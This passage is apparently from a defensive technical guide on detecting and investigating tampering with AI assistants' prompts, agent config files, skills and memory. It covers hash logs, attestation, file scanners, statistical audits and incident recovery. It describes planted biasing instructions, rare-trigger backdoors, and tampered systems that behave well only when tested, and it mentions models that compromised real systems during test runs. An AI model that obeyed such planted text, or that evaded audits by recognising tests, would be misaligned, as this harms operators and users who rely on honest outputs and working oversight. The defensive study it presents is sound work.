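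Such a log can reveal tampering within seconds if someone sets the right alert. A rule that flags unfamiliar accounts would miss an injected command, which runs under the application's own account. The retailer could give its prompt editing page a separate account and raise an alarm whenever another account writes to the prompt table. It could also require every write to match an approved change. For each write, the log should record the time, the account, and the hashes before and after. Metere's design also logs attempts that a person refused, which may be the first sign of an attack.

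Chaining the log's entries by hash makes later edits visible, but someone who controls the whole log can recompute the chain from the altered entry onwards, so the operator needs to copy the latest hash elsewhere at regular intervals. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) arranges a tool log's entries in a tree of hashes, so that an auditor can confirm one entry without reading the rest. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. This method also depends on storing the top hash elsewhere.

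A complete log may still record nothing suspicious. Li and colleagues describe a skill that sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server and left the audit log empty.

### Hardware attestation

The methods so far assume that the checking software is intact. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of that. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected region that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the platform hashes the program it loads into the enclave and signs a statement containing the hash. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The statement also includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old statement.

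*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies hardware attestation to a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. The hardware hashes the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template at launch, and an outside verifier compares the hashes with a published list of approved ones. For each application, the enclave also hashes the full text sent to the model and signs the answer. An auditor could then detect a substituted template or an altered score without seeing the prompt. Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep the list, since an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. He presents a design without measurements and doesn't claim that attestation makes the scores fair.

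*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system for OpenClaw, running on Amazon's cloud, that proves a response passed through a particular safety filter. Verification caught all 10 attempts to change the filter's code and all 200 attempts to alter the signed statement or the response. Generating a response took 25% to 38% longer, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

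However, the hardware measured the filter but not the agent. The agent's private system prompt loads afterwards, so an attacker could replace it and the proof would still verify. To protect against this, an operator would have to add the prompt's hash to the signed statement. Enclaves also have known weaknesses, including attacks that infer their contents from timing.

### The Workloft scan

Most operators will start with something simpler. *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a scanner that the company Workloft published on 31 October. The scanner protects Bob, an agent that runs unattended with real credentials. Workloft built it after several attack campaigns in one week, including 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files.

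The scanner keeps SHA-256 hashes of 116 instruction and hook files in 43 repositories. Each day it searches new or changed files for warning signs, such as long encoded blocks, commands that download and run a script, mentions of credentials beside a network command, and phrases common in prompt injections. It also looks for oversized files, because one campaign had padded its files to about 13 MB. It can check a newly copied repository before the agent reads it. If the scanner finds a match, it alerts a person, who can approve the file.

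Workloft wrote ten malicious files as a test, and the scanner caught all ten. Ten successes are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the true detection rate is p, the chance of catching ten independent files in a row is p¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

The result is therefore compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, with a scanner that misses about a quarter of such files. This bound also assumes the ten files resemble what attackers will send. The same team wrote the rules and the test files, so the test mainly shows that the rules work as intended.

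With the baseline switched off, the rules flagged 3 of the 116 real files, or 2.6%. All three were Workloft's own security hooks. With so few flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%.

Suppose a larger company has 10,000 changed files a year, five of them malicious. At a false-positive rate of 2.6%, the 9,995 harmless changes produce about 260 false alarms. If the scanner catches all five malicious files, about one alarm in 53 is real. One person could handle the resulting five or so alarms a week. The greater risk is that this person stops reading carefully after fifty false alarms.

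The rate for changed files could also differ from 2.6%, which Workloft measured by scanning every existing file once. The baseline suppresses alarms for the three security hooks only while the hooks stay the same. Editing each hook weekly would cause 156 alarms a year from those three alone.

Workloft acknowledges that the first scan accepts whatever is already there, and that an attack in plain language with none of the warning signs could go undetected.

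### Changes phrased in innocent language

The planted sentence that favours one fabric supplier for large orders has no code, web address or suspicious phrase for a rule to match. A language model can at least consider what the sentence means. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, compared both approaches on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. These are some of the results:

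| Detector | How it decides | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and a model (Qwen3.6) | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | A model (Qwen3.6) | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | A model (GPT-5.4) | 94.6% | 30.8% |

At a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, the company with 10,000 changed files a year would get about 630 false alarms. The number could be lower if most changes are one-line edits, which give a reviewer less to object to than a whole skill does.

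Language models improved detection most when attacks were written in plain language instead of code. In a collection of 93 malicious skills with such attacks, two scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% using only their rules. Adding Qwen3.6 raised these figures to 96.8% and 64.5%.

When model-based detectors missed an attack, they had often found it but dismissed it, as in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses. In some of these, the model found instructions to favour one vendor in evaluations but classed them as a quality issue, not a security issue. Another detector dismissed instructions to bias company valuations as a compliance issue. These cases closely resemble the supplier example and the hypothetical edit to Lilli's acquisitions advice. An operator who uses a model for review should therefore tell the model explicitly that unexplained favouritism counts as an attack.

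Better instructions can make a detector more accurate. After Yang and colleagues revised skill-vetter's prompt and tested it with GPT-5.4 on 300 new skills, it wrongly blocked about 9 of the 150 harmless ones, down from 66, and missed about 6 of the 150 malicious ones, down from 11. But a single verdict can be unreliable. Across three identical runs, one detector gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of the skills in a real-world collection. Another detector had 39 misses because the instructions exceeded a size limit and never reached the model, so a reviewing system should reject what it can't read in full.

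Running the skill in a sandbox provides further evidence. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines rules, a model and a record of what each skill did or tried to do. It caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's skill-scanner with a small model caught the same share of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 40 of the harmless ones. A sandbox run won't reveal the supplier instruction unless the test includes a large order.

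No study seems to have directly compared people with models on changes to prompts. The closest evidence is a scan of public repositories by Kapner and colleagues, which included a manual review by one author. The reviewer agreed with the study's final labels in 93% of cases overall, but in only 71% of the disputed cases that a model had decided. Agreement on those disputed cases was slight after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The study can't show whether the reviewer or the label was right when they differed.

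People also tire of constant approval requests, as Metere warns, so it makes sense to ask them only about changes that affect money, permissions or recommendations. A buyer at the retailer could check in a few minutes whether the favoured supplier offers a volume discount. A model could do the same only if it had access to the supplier contracts, and then the retailer would have to protect those from tampering too.

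## Detecting tampering from the system's behaviour

File checks require access to the files, which a customer usually lacks. Suppose the furniture retailer rents its support assistant from a software company that keeps the system prompt secret. If somebody changes the returns period in that prompt, the retailer can find out only from the assistant's answers.

An operator who holds the files may also have to look for tampering in the system's behaviour. The baseline may already include the tampering, or the harness may load text from a place nobody thought to list.

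### Comparing answers with a reference sample

The tester writes a set of questions, sends each one to the system several times and keeps the answers as a reference sample. The tester then sends the same questions again on a schedule, perhaps every night. A statistical test compares the new answers with the reference sample and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The tester raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen limit, often 5%.

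A reference sample collected after the tampering makes the altered answers look normal. An operator who distrusts the sample can rebuild the prompt from reviewed text, run it on the same model and use those answers as the reference. A customer can't do that, but can compare answers with facts it already knows, such as its own returns policy.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used this approach to look for slanted system prompts. They adapted a test that other researchers had designed for finding stolen prompts:

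1. Ask a few open questions about the topic, several times each, under the old and the new prompt.
2. Turn every answer into a vector with an embedding model.
3. Average the vectors in each set and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, pool the old and new answers, split them at random into two sets and measure the similarity again. Repeat many times.
5. Count how often a random split gives averages at least as far apart as the real ones. That share is the p-value.

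In one experiment, the altered prompts gave the model a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this. The test questions were about politics in general. Across three models, the test caught 185 of 186 altered prompts and raised 2 false alarms in 114 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. It also caught all 37 changes to Grok 4's published prompt, which is long, with no false alarms in 13 comparisons, but all 37 trials used the same altered version.

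These are good results for detecting a planted instruction that affects every answer on a subject the tester thought to ask about. An instruction about fabric suppliers would probably barely change answers about politics, so a test that asked only about politics could miss it.

### Testing simple features of the text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured simpler properties of each answer, including its word count, share of words with more than six letters, vocabulary variety, reading difficulty, and sentiment score from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). They compared two sets of answers one feature at a time, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

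To see how the test works, take word count. For any length, one can calculate what share of each set is that long or shorter. The test finds the length at which the two shares differ most:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of the old and new answers with at most x words. If 40% of the old answers and 52% of the new ones have at most 100 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length, D is 0.12. For two sets of n answers, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

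1.36 × √(2/n).

With 100 answers in each set, the limit is 0.19, so a gap of 0.12 would go unnoticed. The limit falls to 0.035 with 3,000 answers in each set.

Dima and colleagues tried altered system prompts on one model, Llama 3 70B. They generated 3,000 fictional book reviews with each of three prompts: the original, the original plus a line calling the model very sad, and the original plus a line calling it very happy. Each added line also told the model to ignore that line. Single reviews from the three sets looked much alike, but the test distinguished every pair of sets (the largest p-value was 0.003).

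The average sentiment score was 0.58 with the original prompt, 0.42 with the sad line and 0.48 with the happy one, so even the happy line made the reviews less positive. The test can detect that something has changed, but the direction of the change is not a reliable guide to the attacker's aim. The study reports no comparison between two sets of reviews from the unaltered Llama prompt, so it gives no false-alarm rate for this case.

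The rest of the study concerns swapped models. One experiment mixed the output of two older OpenAI models to find the smallest detectable change in the mixture. With 22,000 texts in each set, the test based on word count detected a change of two percentage points 84% of the time but never detected a one-point change. It missed the smaller change because replacing 1% of the texts can shift F by at most 0.01, which is below the limit of about 0.013 for 22,000 texts. A planted instruction that affects fewer than 1% of answers would be equally hard to detect with this method.

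### Testing against a trusted copy of the model

A tester who can run the same model locally needs fewer questions. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user questions to the service, once each, and collect 100 answers to each question from the local copy. They score every answer by how unlikely its words are under the local model, then rank the service's answer to each question among the 100 local ones.

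If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answers should rank high, low and in the middle equally often. The Cramér-von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

In one trial, Zhu and colleagues tested a service that secretly added a jailbreak to the system prompt, using three well-known jailbreaks on two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They varied the share of requests that received the hidden prompt from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was between 86% and 90% for all six combinations of jailbreak and model, which means the test missed the hidden prompt mainly when it affected a small share of requests.

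Jailbreak prompts of this kind are blatant and tend to change how a model responds overall. The test did badly on subtle changes. When the service ran either model at slightly reduced numerical precision (8 bits), the average detection rate was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The method also requires open weights, and a tester checking a particular assistant must give the local copy the approved prompt.

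### Results that concern swapped models

Most auditing work in 2026 is about resellers that charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheaper one. Its results are often excellent, but a defender can't assume they carry over to altered prompts.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from short lists, such as lists of numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to the next. An audit sends five such questions 50 times each and costs under five cents for the four models they priced. For each of those four, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time about whether another model had replaced it.

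They then kept the model the same and changed its settings in 26 ways, including the system prompt. With GPT-6 Sol, some harmless changes (a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length) often raised an alarm. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, at least one major change to the system prompt raised no alarm in 100 audits. An alarm from this test therefore can't establish the cause, and the prompt may have been tampered with even if the test raises no alarm.

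Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, designed a test whose result should not depend on the system prompt. It asks questions about obscure numerical facts that a model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and that other models answer differently. They compared it with four earlier tests on endpoints with changed role prompts, retrieved text and temperature (which controls how random the wording is). A false alarm is a verdict of "different model" when the model was the same.

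| Test | Swapped models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 60 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
| IRIS | 48 of 60 | 6 of 30 |
| LLMmap | 46 of 60 | 19 of 30 |
| ZeroPrint | 45 of 60 | 23 of 30 |
| MET | 60 of 60 | 29 of 30 |

KBF's perfect score means that an assistant with an altered prompt would probably pass. KBF could still be useful alongside a test that is sensitive to prompts. If KBF finds the same model but the other test finds a change, the tester can be fairly confident that the model wasn't swapped, and can check the prompt, settings and documents instead.

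Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, study prompts to recognise stolen copies rather than detect tampering. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in answers on average. The figure was 42.9% on mathematics problems, where prompts change the style of reasoning, and only 1.7% on general knowledge questions with fixed answers. The researchers got reliable results from 25 questions, and better ones by choosing questions on which two different prompts had already produced different answers.

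The paper's test has to treat a reworded copy of a prompt as the same prompt, so it would probably also accept a copy with a single planted sentence. The paper's finding about questions is more useful here. Open questions are best for noticing a general change in behaviour, and questions with fixed answers for checking particular facts, such as the 30-day returns period.

### What a proof of computation would cover

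Verifiable computation lets a provider prove that it carried out a stated calculation without revealing its private data. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, apply it to language models in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model.
2. While answering each request, it records the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, and returns a hash of this record with the answer.
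3. An auditor sends questions like any other customer and asks for a proof only after receiving an answer.
4. The provider proves how far the recorded scores are from those the published model gives for the same text. Small differences are normal because processors round numbers differently, but large ones suggest another model.

In trials, the method flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from the right model at reduced precision. The record-keeping slowed the service by 1% or less. A single proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the answer, so the auditor checks only a small sample.

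The trials did not include altered prompts, and what a proof would establish about a prompt depends on who supplies the prompt. If a customer writes the whole input and the provider secretly adds a sentence, the recorded scores come from a different text than the one in the proof, and the tampering should be detectable if it changes the scores enough. But if a retailer rents an assistant with a hidden system prompt, the proof could be valid even if somebody had tampered with that prompt, because the right model did process the text it received.

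To close this gap, the assistant's operator could publish a hash of the approved prompt, and the proof could show that the input began with matching text. Like a signature, this would show that the prompt was approved but not that it was honest. The proof would also have to cover retrieved passages, memory and tool results.

The design assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If a share α of requests is affected and the check recognises an affected answer with probability d, the number of audited requests that leaves only a probability η of missing the problem is

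N = log η / log(1 − αd).

With α at 10%, d at 1% and η at 5%, N is about 3,000. If α is instead 0.01%, so that only one request in 10,000 is affected, N is about three million.

### The limit set by triggers

A test can't reveal a configuration backdoor unless it contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share p of ordinary questions, the chance that n randomly chosen questions include it at least once is

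1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 500 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 questions | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | About 300,000 |

The last column is roughly 3/p, which is easy to remember.

These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that each question is new. Small sample orders will never reveal the purchasing backdoor. Sending the same 500 questions every night for two months makes 30,000 requests, but they have no chance of triggering a backdoor if none of the 500 contains the trigger. A tester therefore needs fresh questions as well as fixed ones for comparison.

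Even when a test includes the trigger, a person or program still has to recognise the one wrong answer among 30,000. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would not detect it, because a change in one answer in 10,000 shifts F by at most 0.0001. By the formula above, a shift of that size would be significant only with about 370 million answers in each set. For rare triggers, the tester has to check each answer separately against a known fact or rule.

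### Tests aimed at what an attacker might want

A tester can improve the odds of detecting tampering by starting with the decisions an attacker could profit from. For the purchasing assistant, the tester might combine five order values, from £200 to £50,000, with 24 pairs of suppliers, which gives 120 cases. In each case, the goods are identical and one supplier's quote is clearly better. The tester sends each case ten times, then swaps the suppliers' names and sends it again. The assistant should recommend the better quote, whichever supplier's name is on it.

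If the assistant normally picks the worse quote 5% of the time, the chance of it doing so in four or more of ten tries is about 1 in 1,000. With 240 versions of the cases, this would happen by chance about once in every four full runs, so the tester should repeat any suspicious case before acting on it. A full run takes 2,400 requests and would almost certainly expose the fabric supplier's advantage.

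The same approach works for other conditions that a tester can guess. The tester can vary the customer's country, the employee's department or the language, or set a test copy's clock to the end of the financial year. The approach fails for a trigger that nobody would guess, such as an odd phrase that the attacker plans to send.

### Watching live answers and tool calls

Live traffic contains the trigger whenever the backdoor does harm, so monitoring real answers avoids the sampling problem. But nobody knows the correct answer to most real questions, so an operator has to monitor things that a program can check.

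A program can check some answers individually. For example, it can pick out any returns period the support assistant states and compare it with the 30 days in the order system. This would catch the planted 14-day period the first time the assistant states it.

Bias appears only across many answers, so detecting it depends heavily on which answers the analyst groups together. Suppose the purchasing assistant makes 600 recommendations a month and, for good reasons, recommends a supplier other than the cheapest in 20% of them. The planted sentence affects the 15 orders above £10,000. Overall, the share rises from 20% to 22%, which is within normal monthly variation. Among the large orders alone, it rises from 20% to 100%. Five such recommendations in a row would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times, so an analyst who looked at large orders separately could become suspicious after ten days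 and about £3,000 of overpayment.

Tool calls are easier to monitor than prose, since each one names a tool and gives it definite values. The retailer could raise an alarm when an agent:

- pays into a bank account that the payment system hasn't used before
- sends an email with an attachment to a new outside address
- looks up orders belonging to someone other than the signed-in customer
- edits its own instruction files or settings
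- calls a tool that its task has never needed.

The tool itself or a gateway in front of it should keep this log, outside the harness. The log won't include hooks, so the operator needs to watch which programs start on the machine and which addresses they contact. That would also reveal an agent whose API address somebody has changed.

Monitoring after the fact can't undo a payment, so the software should hold any unusual call that would be hard to reverse until a person has looked at it. An alarm the next morning may be good enough for ordinary answers.

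None of the studies above measured live monitoring, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Its drawbacks are more certain, since logs of real conversations contain personal data and somebody has to read the alarms. Users can also help detect tampering with little extra effort from the operator, as when they noticed the change to Grok, provided that a complaint about a strange answer reaches someone who can look at the prompt.

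### False alarms

A nightly test with a 5% significance threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year by chance. If the tester repeats each failed test with fresh answers and acts only when both fail, the number drops to about one. A tester who checks several topics or features each night also has to lower the threshold for each one, usually by dividing 5% by the number of tests.

Providers also change their models and equipment. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system prompt changes as one possible cause of different output, alongside further training, reduced precision, different processors, compiler settings and requests sent to a misconfigured server. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 endpoints checked hourly for more than four months. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected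 changes, two replied that they couldn't share details. A customer who asks whether an update caused an alarm may get the same reply.

Trivial differences in output can also affect test results. Zhu and colleagues found that one hosting service left out the space at the start of each answer. A rival test that compares text character by character flagged the service in every trial, but in 21% of trials after they restored the space.

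Approved edits to the prompt are supposed to change the answers, and Kröger and Barkett warn that even correcting a typing error may be enough to trigger a sensitive test. Collecting a new reference sample from the live system after each edit is risky, because an attacker could make a change on the same day and have it accepted as part of the new baseline.

An operator can distinguish tampering from model updates and approved edits by running a second copy of the assistant, which uses the same model from the same provider and loads its prompt directly from the reviewed version. The tester sends each question to both at the same time. Model updates and approved edits affect both, so a lasting difference between their answers suggests an unapproved change in the live system. The copy needs the same documents and settings as the live system, and it doubles the cost of testing. The comparison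 does not help if the attacker has altered the reviewed version itself.

### If the system recognises the tests

A tampered system could behave well only while someone is testing it. Some tests are easy to distinguish from a customer's questions, such as fifty requests in a row to pick a colour, or the same 500 questions from one account at three in the morning. Miao and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both acknowledge that a dishonest reseller could spot test questions and send them to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary questions partly for this reason, but have not tried their test against an opponent who knows how it works.

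How well a system can recognise tests depends on what the attacker controls. A sentence planted in the prompt can refer only to what the model receives, such as the wording of the question or the user's name. An attacker who controls the harness can also use the account, the network address and the timing.

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by using ordinary staff accounts, spreading the requests over the working day and rewording the questions. Fang and colleagues reworked their questions into four other formats, including plain single questions, and the test still detected every swapped model they tried, with no false alarms. With the simpler methods, rewording can itself change the answers. The reference copy described above solves this problem because it receives the new wording too.

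A tester can also compare the system's answers in tests with its answers in live use. If the purchasing assistant recommends the cheapest supplier in every test but rarely does so for real orders of the same size, either the tests are unrealistic or the system is treating tests differently from real orders, and the operator should find out which.

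## Investigating and recovering from tampering

Suppose a nightly test shows that the furniture retailer's purchasing assistant favours one fabric supplier on large orders, and an engineer then finds the planted sentence in its system prompt. Deleting the sentence right away would be a mistake, because the engineer could lose the evidence of when it appeared, the attacker could write it again, and other changes might remain.

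### The order of work

1. Limit what the agent can do. Withdraw its credentials for payments, email and other systems, and stop it writing to shared storage. This prevents further damage while nobody knows what else the attacker changed.
2. Preserve the altered state. Copy the prompt, memory, retrieval index, settings and logs to storage that the agent can't reach, and record their hashes, because repairs will overwrite the originals.
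3. Find the first bad version. Its date shows which backups are safe and which answers are suspect.
4. Close the route by which the attacker wrote the change, or the attacker can alter the restored version too.
5. Restore every affected item, test the result and return the agent's permissions gradually.
6. Correct what the system produced in the meantime. Anyone about to act on a bad answer needs a warning much sooner.

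Matsuoka also starts with containment, because withdrawing credentials and blocking outgoing connections works even if nobody has found the implant (the planted instruction or setting) or its trigger. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends making forensic copies before containment. CoSAI's containment measures include resetting memory and purging conversation history, which destroy evidence, but withdrawing a payment credential leaves the stored prompt unchanged. A responder can therefore withdraw access immediately and make copies before deleting anything. Pausing the agent's machine and saving a snapshot is also better than switching it off, since the current effective prompt may exist only in working memory.

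Ordinary malware can make containment risky. Matsuoka describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025 and would shred the user's files if it could neither spread nor send data out. Blocking its connections might therefore have triggered the deletion. If such malware may be present, the responder should pause the whole machine before disconnecting it from the network.

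If an assistant only gives advice, the retailer has no payment credentials to withdraw and would have to suspend it, or at least stop it from answering on the affected subject. Someone must have the authority to do this at any hour. In CoSAI's example of how to divide the work, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer carries it out.

To find the first bad version, the investigator compares every saved version with the approved text. Checking only a few could miss an attacker who changed the prompt, put it back and changed it again. The investigator then uses the date of the first bad version to find the log entries that may show which account made the change. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions in the project's build settings. Amazon replaced the release and also revoked the token so that the attacker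 couldn't use it again. The investigator should also check everything else that the same account or token could change.

### What each kind of change requires

Matsuoka lists the places where an implant can be and how to reset each one:

| Location | How to reset it | What a hasty repair could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) | Replace them with a known-good version | Other models derived from the bad one |
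| Artifact metadata, such as the template that formats messages for the model | Reinstall it | Templates and loading code, if only the weights are replaced |
| Memory and retrieval store | Quarantine them and rebuild from records of known origin | Planted entries inside a database restored as a whole |
| Start-up prompt | Restore a signed copy | Tampering with the copy, if the agent could write to it |
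| Skills, plugins and hooks | Uninstall them, rebuild the software environment and replace every credential they could reach | Start-up hooks and automatic tasks in the code editor |
| Text in the current conversation | Clear the conversation and quarantine the source | The hostile email or document, which someone may open again |
| Permissions and the systems the agent can change | Revoke and reissue access | Damage already done to those systems |

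Replacing the model addresses only the item in the first row, because the harness reloads the other stored items. Clearing a conversation removes text from the current session, but a hook like the one Mini Shai-Hulud installed runs again when the next session starts.

An operator that runs its own model can narrow down where the tampering is by replacing one item at a time in an isolated copy of the system. If the bias towards the supplier disappears with a clean prompt and returns with the suspect one, the prompt is the likely cause. This test can mislead if the implant has two parts. Matsuoka describes a hybrid in which a weak tendency in the weights only affects behaviour when combined with planted text. Replacing either part would stop the behaviour, so the investigator might repair one and leave the other in place.

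The retailer can rebuild its retrieval index from approved documents, but an agent's memory often has no original to rebuild from. A reasonable compromise is to keep notes that predate the first bad version and readmit later ones only if their source is known and trustworthy. This also removes any notes the agent based on the planted note. Approvals need resetting too, because a reinstalled skill may inherit its old approval.

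### How a removed implant can return

Synchronisation can undo a repair within minutes. Suppose the retailer's developers share agent settings through a service that keeps whichever copy changed last. An engineer restores the clean settings on Monday, while one developer's laptop is offline and still holds the altered file. If a program on the laptop has re-saved that file since the repair, the service may treat it as the newest version and send it to everyone when the laptop reconnects. The engineer should turn synchronisation off, repair every copy and then reconnect the machines one at a time, checking the file hashes each time.

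Agents that share a memory or exchange messages can cause the same problem. If the retailer cleans the purchasing agent's memory but not the stock agent's, the stock agent may pass the false bank details back in its next message. Employees may also have saved the assistant's answers containing false information in reports on the shared drive, which the nightly indexing program copies into the retrieval store. That information then appears to come from a trusted employee.

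Backups fail when tampering goes unnoticed for longer than the operator keeps each backup. If the retailer keeps only seven nightly backups and finds on 11 June that the attacker changed the prompt on 1 June, all seven contain the planted sentence. Prompts and settings are small enough to keep every version indefinitely. Even a clean backup can bring back the weakness that let the attacker in, such as an old permission or unpatched program, so the responder has to apply the fix again after restoring. Matsuoka also warns that an attacker may target the backups, and recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

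After the repair, the retailer should test the assistant with ordinary requests and with the known trigger, which is an order above £10,000. Matsuoka proposes restoring network and messaging access step by step, after the operator has replaced credentials and checked that the permission rules work.

### Estimating how many answers are suspect

The number of suspect answers depends on how heavily people use the system, how long the change was in place and how often requests met its trigger:

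suspect answers = prompts per day × days undetected × share that met the trigger

CodeWall's figure of 500,000 prompts a month for Lilli gives a sense of scale. Suppose an attacker had changed its prompt and nobody noticed for ten days:

500,000 × 10/30 ≈ 167,000 prompts

167,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1,670 suspect answers

The second line assumes that 1% of prompts met the trigger. If the planted instruction applied to every conversation, all 167,000 answers would be suspect. At five minutes per answer, one person would need about three and a half working weeks to review 1,670 answers and around eight years to review 167,000.

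The estimate's accuracy depends on the start date. If the last version that anyone can confirm as good is 30 days old, the estimate rises from 1,670 to 5,000. It also includes all answers that might be wrong, even if they did no harm. The model may have ignored the instruction in some of them, and some users will have checked the answer or never used it.

The reviewers also need to know which 1% to read. A search can easily find orders above £10,000, but it can miss questions about a company acquisition that don't use the word "acquisition". The reviewers should also read a random sample of the roughly 165,000 answers that the search didn't select. If they read 300 and find none affected, up to 1% of the unselected answers, or about 1,650, could still be affected (at the usual 95% confidence level). Finding none in a sample of 3,000 lowers that limit to about 165.

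Companies have done reviews on this scale when they had the records. Matsuoka reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had reached and compromised real organisations' systems. Two of the affected organisations it contacted had not noticed the compromise.

### The records needed for each request

| Record | What it helps to establish | What to use if it is missing |
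|---|---|---|
| Time, user and session | Who received the answer | Login records |
| Hash of the assembled system prompt | Whether the altered text was in use | Dates from the change log or backups |
| Question and original answer | Whether the trigger was present and what the user was told | Emails, documents and users' recollections |
| Retrieved passages and memory notes, with versions | Whether a poisoned item reached the model | A repeated search on a backup from that date |
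| Tool calls, with their values and results | What the agent did | Records in the payment, email or order system |
| Model version and settings | Whether a model update explains the change in behaviour | The provider's release dates |

CoSAI's list of useful fields covers most of these, including retrieved documents and tool calls. It has no separate field for the prompt version, although CoSAI recommends versioning system prompts and considers it essential that investigators can retrieve them. Matching requests to versions by time alone is unreliable while a change is spreading, since some servers may still be using the old text. Logging the stored prompt's version number would also miss text that other code adds to the prompt, as happened with Grok in July 2025. Logging a hash of the text sent avoids both problems. Each hash takes 32 bytes, or 16 megabytes for 500,000 requests a month,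 and the operator needs to store each distinct prompt only once.

Full questions and answers take more space than hashes and document identifiers and often contain personal data, so the operator has to decide how long to keep them. If it deletes them after a week, it can't find all the answers from a ten-day incident. It could keep the hashes and identifiers for longer, which would at least show how many requests were exposed and when.

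If the original answers are unavailable, an investigator can put the altered prompt into an isolated copy of the system and send it typical questions. This shows which subjects the change affects and roughly how often, but not what a particular user was told, because answers to the same question can vary. The investigator may have to treat every decision on the affected subjects made while the altered prompt was in use as suspect.

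Records from other systems can sometimes fill the gap. Suppose that for ten days the support assistant gave customers the 14-day returns period, and the retailer kept no chats. Refund records show who returned something, but not who gave up or was turned away by staff. The order system can list everyone whose purchase was 15 to 30 days old during those ten days, and the retailer can write to all of them.

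### Whom to tell and which decisions to reopen

Even if no breach-notification law applies, the retailer should tell people who relied on altered advice, starting with those who can still avoid a loss, such as an employee about to approve an order. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a security non-profit, recommends alerting internal users and downstream consumers during containment and giving them temporary rules, such as not pasting the assistant's output into critical work.

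A useful notice gives the dates, the affected subjects and what the reader should check again. The statement "No customer data was taken" could wrongly reassure a client who received bad advice, even if it is true. If the investigators suspect an employee, they can keep the details of the evidence to a small group and still tell everyone which answers to stop using.

Customers and clients should hear about errors that may have affected them. OWASP describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a nonexistent policy on bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. A company whose assistant had been tampered with would be unwise to assume that the attacker's involvement removes its responsibility, though it might argue that its case was different because nobody had attacked Air Canada's chatbot.

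Other organisations may also need a warning. If the change came through a skill or package, its publisher and the marketplace can alert other users. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a playbook for cooperation between companies and government on AI security incidents.

The retailer should then reopen decisions, starting with those that have the most at stake and can still be changed. An unsigned supply contract comes before a delivered order of the same value. For each decision, someone who hasn't seen the assistant's answer should work from the original documents, because a persuasive answer can influence the second judgement too. Asking the restored assistant again is a weaker check, because the assistant may still use an unrepaired source.

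Reviewers need to take particular care with advice that plays down a risk. Every sentence in it may be true, so a reviewer who looks only for errors can miss the problem. The reviewer has to list the relevant risks independently and check which ones the advice left out.

### What official guidance covers

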